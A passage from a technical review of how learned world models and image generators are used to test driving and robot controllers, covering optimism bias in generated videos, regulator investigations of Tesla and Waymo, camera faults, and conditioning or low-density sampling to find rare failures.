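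The comparison favours the new model, which trained on other videos from the accident collection used in the test, whereas Vista and GEM ran as released. Some of its advantage may come from familiarity with dashcam footage rather than from seeing accidents, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The tests also contrast collisions with uneventful driving. Near misses would be harder, because the model would have to tell a miss of half a metre from a hit.

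The 8 per cent false collision rate is also based on only four clips, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 19 per cent. Its practical importance depends on how rare real collisions are. Suppose a controller collides in one run out of 500, and treat each run as one clip. In 1,500 runs there should be three collisions, and the model would show two or three of them. It would also show about 120 false collisions at the 8 per cent rate, or about 15 if the rate were only 1 per cent. The model is much better than Vista at predicting an imminent crash, but its raw collision count would be a poor estimate of how often this controller crashes.

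Testers can prescribe rare events instead of waiting for the model to predict them. The same model accepts a path for another road user, drawn as a moving box. The team tried this with artificial collision courses and evasive paths in 158 recorded scenes. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, generated vehicles moved sideways by 96 per cent of the prescribed amount and pedestrians by 84 per cent. A pedestrian meant to step one metre into the road may therefore move somewhat less than a metre.

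### The pedestrian dummy

A world model can also help a car choose between actions. The car generates a video for each candidate path, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the path with the best score. The Wisconsin team tried this on 200 scenes from a driving benchmark in which only one of two controllers succeeded. The average driving score was 0.637 when choosing with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the new model's. Always making the right choice would have given 0.959.

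They then pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a research van. In each of six trials, they picked five moments before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. At each moment, the world model had to choose between driving on and braking, and the human driver's action counted as correct.

| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
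|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Model trained with accident videos | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The new model made three mistakes, each time braking too early, at the last moment before the dummy moved. Vista chose to drive on in 51 of the 60 cases. In one of its videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance from the van.

This is good evidence that the bias affects decisions as well as pictures, and that the repair works on a camera that supplied none of the training data. But there were only six trials, and five moments from one crossing are not independent. A person drove the van throughout. The new model needs 23 seconds to generate one clip, which is far too slow for use in a moving car. Still, a single graphics processor could generate 30,000 clips in about eight days.

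### Robot actions that should fail

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on robot world models. They took actions that complete a task, such as placing an apple in a crate, and altered them so that the task should fail. For example, the hand might grip too weakly or let go halfway. They then checked whether the generated video showed the task failing. Across 12 model configurations, the score ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100.

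Training on more successful demonstrations made one model better at ordinary tasks but worse at showing failures. Its task completion score rose from 14 to 92, while its failure preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger model did not help, as the 14-billion-parameter version of the original model scored only 12.8 on failure preservation.

These scores are only rough estimates of how often each model shows a false success. Eleven of the 12 are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 cases and that the scores are uncertain by up to 16 percentage points either way. The models that take written instructions also had an easier test, because their prompts spelled out the failure ("using only 0.1 newton of grip force"). Wan 2.1, one of these models, has the best score, but Yang and colleagues warn from a pilot study that its videos may be too poor to show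 a recognisable success.

They also assume that every altered action would really fail. Xu and colleagues altered actions in the same six ways, at a range of severities, and carried them out in a simulator. In their main test set, 484 of the altered runs failed and 1,196 still succeeded. These proportions depend on how severely the actions were altered, so they don't transfer directly to *MiraBench*. Still, some of its apparent false successes may have been correct predictions.

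### When less optimism is not better prediction

Xu and colleagues used their verified runs to repair existing models by training them further on the altered actions, both failed and successful, alongside the original data. One of the models gives each planned action a score between 0 and 1 for how well the task will go, and they counted a score above 0.5 for a failing action as optimistic.

They also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful action scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison model had the same amount of extra training, but only on the official data.

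| Test tasks | Model | Failing actions scored as successes | Successful actions scored as failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Comparison | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Repaired | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-10 | Comparison | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10 | Repaired | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

The repair worked on LIBERO-Goal, but it caused more false alarms. A low optimism figure means little by itself, as the LIBERO-10 results show. The model gave almost every LIBERO-10 action a low score, so it rarely rated a failure as a success, but its scores did not distinguish failures from successes. The repair used altered actions only from LIBERO-Goal, and it changed almost nothing on LIBERO-10.

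The kind of failure in the training data matters too. With the number of failures held equal, training on altered versions of successful actions produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores of successes and failures, compared with only 0.014 for fresh failures collected by running the controller. This supports the argument about one action per scene, since with altered runs the training data includes two outcomes from the same starting point.

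In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, the model trained only on successes produced videos of apparent success for 27 of 30 failing actions. Two repaired models did so for 10 and 12 of the 30. The repair can worsen performance in models that also choose the robot's actions. In one kitchen simulation, a version trained on failed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

### Why weak controllers gain most

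Optimism bias distorts success rates in a predictable way. Let $p$ be a controller's real success rate, $b$ the share of its failures that the world model turns into successes, and $c$ the share of its successes that the model turns into failures. The success rate in the world model is then

$$p_{\text{wm}} = (1-c)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-b-c)\,p.$$

If $c$ is zero, the overestimate is $b(1-p)$. With $b$ = 0.5, a controller that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed 60 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time appears to succeed 95 per cent of the time. The overestimate is largest for weak controllers because they have more failures that the model can show as successes.

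Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, found this pattern when they compared two world models with a simulator. Both overestimated success, especially for weaker versions of a controller, which made the differences between versions look smaller. In a similar comparison in *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model's success rates followed the line 0.087 + 0.919$p$. By the formula above, that corresponds to a model that turns about 9 per cent of failures into successes and hardly any successes into failures. The baseline's videos did show robots completing tasks after failed grasps. *DreamTrue*'s own model removed nearly all of the overall bias, but its success rates were still off by an average of 7 percentage points.

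To repair the model, Liu and colleagues added recordings of the controller's own runs, including failed ones, and trained the model on sequences that continue from its own generated frames. They also trained a second network to compare whole generated sequences with real ones that had the same actions. The AUROC for telling successful from failed actions rose from 0.712 to 0.849. Without the second network it reached 0.791, so more than half of the gain came from the extra recordings and the longer training sequences.

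### Comparisons with real robots

If $b$ and $c$ are about the same for every controller, the formula is linear, and the ranking stays correct even when every rate is wrong. Trials on real robots mostly support this.

The largest such study is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the model accurately ranked eight versions of a controller. The team then edited the starting images to add toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would harm performance most, a new background less, and extra toys least.

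But its success rates were too low. Optimism bias is common but not universal, so a tester can't assume the direction of the error. Choromanski and colleagues mention objects that appear from nowhere and difficulty with contact between small objects. Either fault could plausibly spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Other studies also found that world models rank controllers in roughly the same order as real trials do. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its simulated results and over 1,000 real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replayed the actions of six controllers, in 90 sessions each, in a world model whose training included failures. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models made tasks look easier than they were, but the improved one tracked differences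 between controllers better. That comparison used only five real runs per task and controller.

These correlations don't measure how much a world model overestimates success rates. If three controllers with real success rates of 20, 50 and 80 per cent scored 60, 75 and 90 per cent in a world model, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. The other usual measure, mean maximum rank violation, would also miss the error and give its best score, 0, because it counts only pairs of controllers ranked in the wrong order.

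Rankings can also go wrong when controllers fail in different ways. Suppose controller A succeeds in 70 per cent of real runs and controller B in 80 per cent. A's failures are mostly slight slips, and the world model shows 60 per cent of its failures as successes. B mostly fails by missing the object, and the model shows only 10 per cent of its failures as successes. In the world model, A therefore scores 88 per cent and B scores 82. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when two controllers have similar real success rates, as candidates for a safety-critical job usually do.

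### Similar success rates, different failures

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models also show the right failures. They ran five controllers on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, in the simulator and in seven world models. For every failed run, experts recorded whether the robot had planned wrongly or carried out a sound plan badly, and at which stage it failed.

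The best world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, but the correlation for how often each controller failed at each stage was 0.052, which is practically zero. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain this, because repeating the tests in the simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one controller failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of simulator runs. In one of the world models, only 6 per cent of runs failed this way and 46 per cent failed when the robot put a block down, so an engineer relying on that model would have tried to fix the wrong step.

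Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a controller fail. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one controller's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. For the same change, four of the seven world models showed an improvement, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, the models understated the effect in 95.2 per cent of comparisons. That figure somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers selected changes with large effects, where errors are more likely to be underestimates. Even so, a world model is a poor tool for finding the limits within which a controller is safe.

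### Failures that also happened in reality

World models can still reveal real dangers. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards and ran their strongest controller in each. The robot in the video touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

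This is the most direct evidence that failures in a world model can transfer to a real system. But the examples were selected, and there is no count of predicted failures that did not recur, so they don't show how often failures transfer. They also can't reveal dangers the video model missed. In both failures, a robot follows an instruction without accounting for something in plain view, and a model needs less physical accuracy to show that than to predict whether a grip will hold.

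These models can sometimes predict even contact correctly. *WMPO* (2025) describes a model that learned that a square block will not go onto a stick when the two are misaligned, and reports that wrong predictions were relatively rare. In the error it illustrates, the video was accurate until the last frame, where it failed to show the block getting stuck.

Testers can also counter the optimism by steering a video model towards worse outcomes for the same actions, as *StressDream* (2026) does. It flagged some recorded runs that had succeeded, and the paper argues that many of these were risky. That is reasonable for a robot that narrowly avoids dropping a glass, but if a successful run can count as risky, false alarms are hard to identify. Like any search, steering can help find outcomes that the model treats as too unlikely, but not outcomes that it cannot generate.

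### Searching for success, and correcting a failure rate

Optimism bias makes failures harder to find, and it can also mislead a search for good actions by making bad ones look successful. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) searched for action sequences that scored highly in a world model, using the cross-entropy method, which testers also use to find failures. Longer searches could produce plans that the planner scored highly but that failed in the simulator. None of the scores the study tried could reliably distinguish these plans from ones that worked.

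Training a controller inside an optimistic model carries the same risk, but can still be worthwhile if real trials follow. On four real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues' controller gained 8 percentage points on average from training in the unrepaired world model and 20 points from training in the repaired one.

An engineer who wants an actual failure rate has to correct for $b$. Every real failure has a probability of $1-b$ of appearing as one in the world model, so

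$$\text{real failure rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{failure rate in the world model}}{1-b}.$$

If 30,000 runs in the world model produce no failures, the failure rate in the model is below 0.01 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model shows only 9 per cent of real collisions, as Vista did half a second before impact, the bound on the real rate rises to 0.11 per cent. This correction requires a set of real failures like those the controller would cause, because $b$, the share of real failures that the model leaves out, differs between kinds of failure. If the model never shows a certain kind, $b$ is 1, and runs without failures put no limit on the real rate of that kind.

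## Reports from vehicles in service: glare, odd markings and faulty sensors

An engineer needs a collection of real failures to estimate how many a world model leaves out. Official crash investigations and recalls are the main public source. They describe vehicles that failed in low sun, at closed ramps and repeatedly at one intersection, but they rarely give enough information to estimate how often such failures happen.

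### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes using camera images alone, while a human driver supervises. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating the software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the first stage of the investigation identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to recognise that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only just before the impact. In the crashes identified through Tesla's answers to NHTSA, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

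The investigation centres on a monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The company started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

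In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says this step typically precedes a recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla 24 questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It extended the deadline for eight of them, including the one about Tesla's tests and simulations, to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The regulator does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since.

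A monitor of this kind is especially easy to misjudge when it is tested on images from a generator that never draws glare. Suppose monitor A never gives a warning, while monitor B catches 90 per cent of glare images and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of clear ones. On 10,000 generated images without glare, A makes no errors and B makes ten. On 10,000 real images, 50 of them with glare, A misses all 50, while B misses five and gives about ten false alarms. An engineer who relied on the generated images would choose A. Nothing in the documents suggests that Tesla chose a monitor this way, but NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections in poor visibility, and why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

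Which of the five ways of losing a condition would apply here must be inferred, as in every case below. A small dataset might contain no glare or fog. Tesla's cars must have recorded plenty of both, so a model trained on that much data is more likely to get their consequences wrong. In thick fog, the vehicle ahead may be invisible for several seconds. A conventional simulator still stores its position, but a video world model has to carry it over from earlier frames. If the model loses it, the simulated car drives through the place where the vehicle should be, and the run counts as safe.

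A fleet's high mileage makes it likely that one of its cars has met a given condition, but it doesn't show that the condition got into the training data or that the network learned to handle it. In one of the posts that NHTSA asks Tesla to justify, the company wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". NHTSA more usefully asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the monitor's training, validation and test sets contain.

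### The white trailer

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". News reports such as DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) repeated this account. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, cite the crash as an example of the danger of not testing rare inputs.

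In the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a witness said that sun glare was not a problem. The car was also heading east at 4:36 in the afternoon, so the sun was behind it. A pale trailer could still have blended into a pale sky, but the Board concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing its path.

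NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the car did not brake for the trailer. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's classifier relied on a large dataset of vehicles seen from behind, so the side of a trailer did not count as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. When NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing in front. This suggests that the failure did not depend on a white trailer or a bright sky. NHTSA found no defect, because such systems were not expected to handle crossing traffic.

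The two explanations require different tests. If poor contrast caused the failure, engineers should search for pale objects against pale skies, and a dark trailer would have been safer. A dark trailer would have been just as dangerous if the classifier had no category for a trailer's side. The sky may have contributed too, and only a test with trailers of different colours could separate the two causes.

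A generator trained on the same rear views would probably never have drawn the side of a trailer, because its training data contained none. The search method that Dola and colleagues propose would not have helped. It divides each latent input into intervals of equal probability and picks images so that every combination of intervals from, say, any three inputs occurs at least once. Nine latent inputs with 20 intervals each give about 500 billion full combinations, but covering every three-way combination could in principle take as few as 8,000 images. The method can also search only the outer parts of the latent space, where rare images lie. There, Dola and colleagues report a 111-fold improvement in finding faults over an earlier generator-based method. This works well for kinds of image that the generator can draw but draws too rarely. But the generator learns its latent space from the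 recorded data, so a search of the outer parts would turn up unusual rear views rather than the side of a trailer.

### Closed ramps, flood water and one intersection

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

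Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The recall report doesn't distinguish between a bad decision and a failure of perception. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar (a laser scanner), so the defect is better evidence about unusual road layouts than about cameras.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Since the cars run similar software, a layout that misleads one can easily mislead the next. Such a failure can be very rare per mile across the fleet and still be common at one site on one night. A generator would most likely miss it because nobody had recorded that arrangement of signs and cones, even if the training data contained thousands of cones.

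An earlier Waymo recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A world model could draw this flood perfectly and still hide the failure if it showed the car coming out on the other side.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), citing 58 reports, including 14 crashes. The reports describe cars that drove through red lights, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. In some cases the car stopped at a red light and then drove on while the light was still red, so the car can't simply have failed to detect the signal at first.

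Several of these incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. The regulator doesn't identify what about the intersection caused the errors. As with the runway intersection in the taxiing tests, a local feature can matter a great deal but barely affect an average. Recordings from the whole country might include a few images of this intersection, but a generator trained on them would probably not reproduce whatever is unusual about it.

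### Faults in the camera

Some image problems come from the camera rather than from things in the scene, such as glare and cones. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) catalogues these faults. One is flare, which even modern lenses don't eliminate. Light reflects off the lenses inside the camera and produces coloured spots in a line.

The table adds several other common faults. Apart from the description of flare, its contents are inferences from how cameras and generators work.

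| Fault | Effect on the image | How long it lasts | How a generator would most likely miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Coloured spots in a line | While the light stays at a similar angle; the spots move as the car turns | Training loses it, because the spots cover few pixels |
| Dirt on the lens | A dark or blurred patch in a fixed place | Until someone cleans the lens | Nobody recorded it, because test crews keep lenses clean |
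| Condensation | Soft edges and low contrast | Minutes, clearing gradually | Nobody recorded it |
| Dead or stuck pixels | Black or white points or lines in a fixed place | Every frame from then on | No latent input can express it |
| Wrong exposure | Bright areas turn white or dark areas turn black | About a second at a tunnel exit, longer if the exposure control is faulty | The search excludes it, because it looks like an artefact |
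| Loss of colour | A grey image | Every frame until repair | Nobody recorded it |

Engineers can inject many of these faults by altering ordinary images. The *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* catalogue produces colourless pictures with the weights from a television standard, which give each pixel the brightness

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.$$

On American roads, a yellow line separates opposing traffic and a white one separates lanes going the same way. After this fault, a controller would have to tell them apart by brightness alone, which is 1 for pure white and 0.886 for pure yellow when each colour runs from 0 to 1. Dirt or shade could easily cancel out that 11 per cent difference.

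How much a fault matters also depends on how the image is processed before it reaches the controller. The taxiing controller that Julian and colleagues built receives only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each 16-by-16 square. A column of pixels stuck at black therefore changes nothing on plain tarmac, but a column stuck at white supplies all 16 of the brightest pixels in each of the eight squares it crosses. The controller then receives a solid white stripe from top to bottom, which looks rather like a centreline.

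A real centreline moves across the image when the aircraft steers, but the stripe would stay in the same place. If the network identified it as the centreline, it would estimate the same position error every second, and steering wouldn't reduce that error. It would take a test to find out whether the network would do this. A generator that drew the stripe in one frame and dropped it in the next would hardly test for the problem.

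### Crashes without mileage

Investigators count failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of miles driven. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automated systems switched on. Nine years later, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking for these figures by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would leave the crash rate in glare unknown. If 0.5 per cent of FSD's miles are driven in poor visibility, the rate of poor-visibility crashes per mile in those conditions is 200 times their rate per FSD mile overall. If the share is 5 per cent, it is 20 times.

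Death rates can mislead even when the mileage is known. After the Williston crash, Tesla pointed out that it was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. With a single death, the 95 per cent interval for Autopilot runs from about one in 23 million miles to one in five billion, which is too wide to show whether it was safer or more dangerous than average. The comparison is also uneven because Tesla intended Autopilot for highways, while the national figure covers all roads.

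The count of failures is also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash records also limit what the public can learn.

Manufacturers disclose even less about their testing. None of the investigations and recalls described here mentions a test with a learned image generator, so none documents a case in which such a test missed a failure that later happened on the road. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, since the two Waymo recall reports don't describe any testing of the software before the failures. The regulator has asked Tesla for its simulations and for the number of glare, fog and dust examples in its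 datasets, but Tesla can ask for its answers to be kept confidential.

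## Remedies within the generator: conditioning and targeted data

Developers can make light and weather explicit inputs to the generator, alongside the vehicle's state. A tester who suspects that low sun makes a controller fail can then request images with low sun instead of waiting for the generator to produce them by chance. This approach is called conditional generation, and the GANs in the taxiing and braking tests already use it for position, heading and distance.

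### Asking for low sun

Write $c$ for a condition such as glare. The overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

Random sampling takes both factors from the generator. If $c$ is an input, the generator supplies only the second, and $P(c)$ can come from weather records. In the earlier example, glare occurs in 0.5 per cent of runs and makes the controller fail in 40 per cent of those. A tester who asks for glare has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure within six runs, whereas random sampling needs 1,500 runs for the same chance. A thousand glare runs would give an estimated failure rate in glare of 40 per cent, plus or minus three percentage points, and multiplying by 0.5 per cent gives the true overall rate of 0.2 per cent.

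Conditioning largely solves the problem of missing weight but does little about missing support. A glare label controls when the generator draws glare, but the generator still has to learn what glare looks like from its training images. If only a few of them show glare, it may return near-copies of those, and if none do, the label has no learned meaning. Each condition therefore still needs its own audit.

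### The sun's height as an input

Akinwande and colleagues built a generator of this kind for the colour version of the braking task. They ran 240 approaches to an obstacle in the CARLA driving simulator, each with one sun height between 0° and 90°, and recorded 13,056 frames. They set aside 50 whole approaches for testing, so no test frame has near-duplicates from the same approach in the training set.

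The generator turns the state into a coarse grid of features and enlarges it in three stages, which settles the geometry of the scene. The sun's height $z$ enters only after that. Each feature map $h$ becomes

$$(1+\gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z),$$

where γ and β are linear functions of $z$, plus a constant, with learned coefficients. This rescales and shifts a whole map at once. The generator combines the maps into an image, applies the same operation to that image, and squeezes the result into the permitted range of brightness.

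So, for a given state, each pixel's value before the final squeeze is a quadratic function of the sun's height. A quadratic fits a scene that brightens gradually well, but it fits a moving shadow poorly, because pixels near the shadow's edge have to switch abruptly from dark to light, each at a different sun height. The shadow that disturbed Boeing's taxiing network was this kind of effect.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their generated images with 2,487 test frames using structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Their models scored 0.713 on grey images and 0.823 on colour ones, while the GANs from earlier work scored 0.449 and 0.489. The GANs got the average brightness about right but lost the structure of the scene. The new models are also far smaller, with around 30,000 parameters each, compared with 430,000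 and 3.86 million for the GANs.

The colour comparison somewhat favours the new model, which received the true sun height for each frame, while the GAN's latent inputs stayed at the middle of their range. The GANs' training images are also unpublished, so they may come from different scenes or lighting. The grey model did not receive the sun height and still scored much better than the GAN on structure, although its pixel error was only slightly lower (0.167 against 0.186).

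For verification, the team divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They sampled each cell to look for crashes, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe. Much of the improvement came from working backwards, by computing which states can lead to a collision and showing that the car can't be in any of them.

| Generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
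|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with sun height | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure hadn't yet reached 1,822 of the undecided colour cells, so the results in that row may still improve. The complete result for the grey GAN is impressive, but it covers only the same images as before, with each latent input limited to ±0.01.

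Braking distance accounts for most of the unsafe cells. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Repeating this calculation over the whole grid gives roughly 3,300 cells that contain a state from which no controller could stop in time. Bad images or bad decisions could be responsible for only the remaining unsafe cells, of which there are fewer than 200.

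For the colour model, if a cell is proved safe, the simulated car starting from it stops in time at every sun height from 0° to 90°, even if the height jumps about 20 times a second. That range leaves out night, rain and a dirty lens. It may also leave out most glare, because whether a low sun shines into the lens depends on the sun's compass direction, which is not an input to this generator.

Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested on simulated frames, and they acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". For the colour test, they also replaced the published controller's distance estimator with a simpler network that is easier to verify but has more than twice the error on test frames (38 centimetres against 17).

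### Conditions described in words

Developers can't build in an input for every condition, but a text-to-image model lets a tester request anything that words can describe. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to look for weaknesses in an image classifier. They generated pictures of a fly, for example, and collected those the classifier got wrong. A captioning model described these pictures, and they used the descriptions as new prompts. A description that raised the failure rate indicated a probable weakness.

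| Subject | Failure rate, plain prompt | Added detail | Failure rate with the detail | Failure rate, real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Green background | 0.64% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | On a flower | 4.11% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | In a net | 6.31% | 18% |

Some of these weaknesses carried over to photographs. The classifier labeled none of 30 web images of flies as bees, but it mislabeled two of 30 images of flies on flowers as bees.

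The last column is worrying for a safety test because the classifier failed on real images at least 17 times as often as on images generated from a plain prompt. The real rates probably come from only about 50 pictures per subject, but sampling error can't explain gaps this large. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more "canonical and conservative" images. A tester who asks for glare might similarly get a picturesque scene with the road clearly visible below the sun.

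A generator can also produce rare cases too often for a given prompt. Nine of 100 generated crayfish were blue, a colour that occurs in about one crayfish in 10,000. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the method can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, tested a vehicle detector by cutting a car out of a real photograph and using a diffusion model to generate new surroundings from prompts for fog, glaring sun, snow or night. They also adjusted the model's starting noise to make the detector more likely to fail. The detector failed on 6.58 per cent of the generated images. That is probably five failures in 76 images, since the paper reports similarity scores for 76 images of the car and five out of 76 is 6.58 per cent. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 15 per cent.

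If the car is left unchanged, the new surroundings probably caused the error. But a car photographed in daylight still looks daylit in a night scene. Glare also can't wash out the unchanged car, though that is presumably how glare most often hides cars.

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, is the most ambitious system of this kind. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce both camera images and lidar data. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the data that companies collect on the road. Waymo (2026) argues that Genie 3's broader knowledge lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, these include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential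 area. Engineers can change the car's actions, the scene's layout and the behaviour of other road users, or type a prompt.

This is a plausible way to widen a generator's support, since other people's cameras have recorded plenty of floods. The evidence consists of example clips, which show that the model can generate a flood. Checking that it also gets the consequences right would require matching recordings from real floods.

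DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column on world models in driving, points out that Waymo's flood-water recall came in May and covered about 3,800 cars. Waymo had presented a model that can generate floods three months earlier. The column rightly warns against blaming the world model for the recalls, because nobody outside Waymo knows whether the company had tested the recalled software on generated floods or, if it had, how the cars behaved.

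### Steering towards rare images

Labels and prompts require someone to think of the condition, whereas low-density sampling guides the generator towards unusual images of any kind. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that ordinary sampling from a diffusion model rarely produces images like the rare ones in a dataset. Their sampler steers each image towards sparse regions as it removes noise. A second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, keeps the sampler away from regions that are sparse only because the images there look wrong.

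*Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* does without the extra training. Diffusion models often use a classifier to pull an image towards its label, and this method reverses the pull. At each step, with $x_t$ the noisy image, $\hat x_0$ the model's current guess at the clean one and $y$ the label, it in effect samples from

$$\tilde p(x_t \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid y)\; \frac{p(y \mid \hat x_0)^{\,b}}{p(y \mid x_t)^{\,a}}.$$

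Raising $a$ favours images that are harder for the classifier to recognise, which increases recall but lowers image quality. Raising $b$ keeps images closer to something recognisable and has the opposite effect. A tester has to choose a balance between the two, and images of a severe sensor fault are likely to fall at the high-$a$ end, where they resemble poor-quality output.

Dola and colleagues instead steer the generator through its latent inputs, using the combinatorial method described earlier. When each latent input follows a bell curve, the probability of landing at a given distance from the centre is known exactly. They can therefore define a band that contains only about one random draw in 10,000 and cover every three-way combination of intervals within it. For runway images from the taxiing task, this took 15,400 tests and 64 seconds. An hour of random sampling produced 1.7 billion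 latent points, but only 169,000 fell in the band, and they missed 15 per cent of the combinations.

Dola and colleagues also checked whether rare images reveal more faults. They trained two networks for each task and counted a fault when the two disagreed. For steering, disagreement meant turning in opposite directions with a difference of more than 5 per cent of the full range.

| Task | Faults, ordinary region | Faults, rare band | Coverage of real test images |
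|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 75% |
| Runway images | 12.9% | 17.0% | 90% |
| Simulated road driving | 6.0% | 6.0% | 27% |

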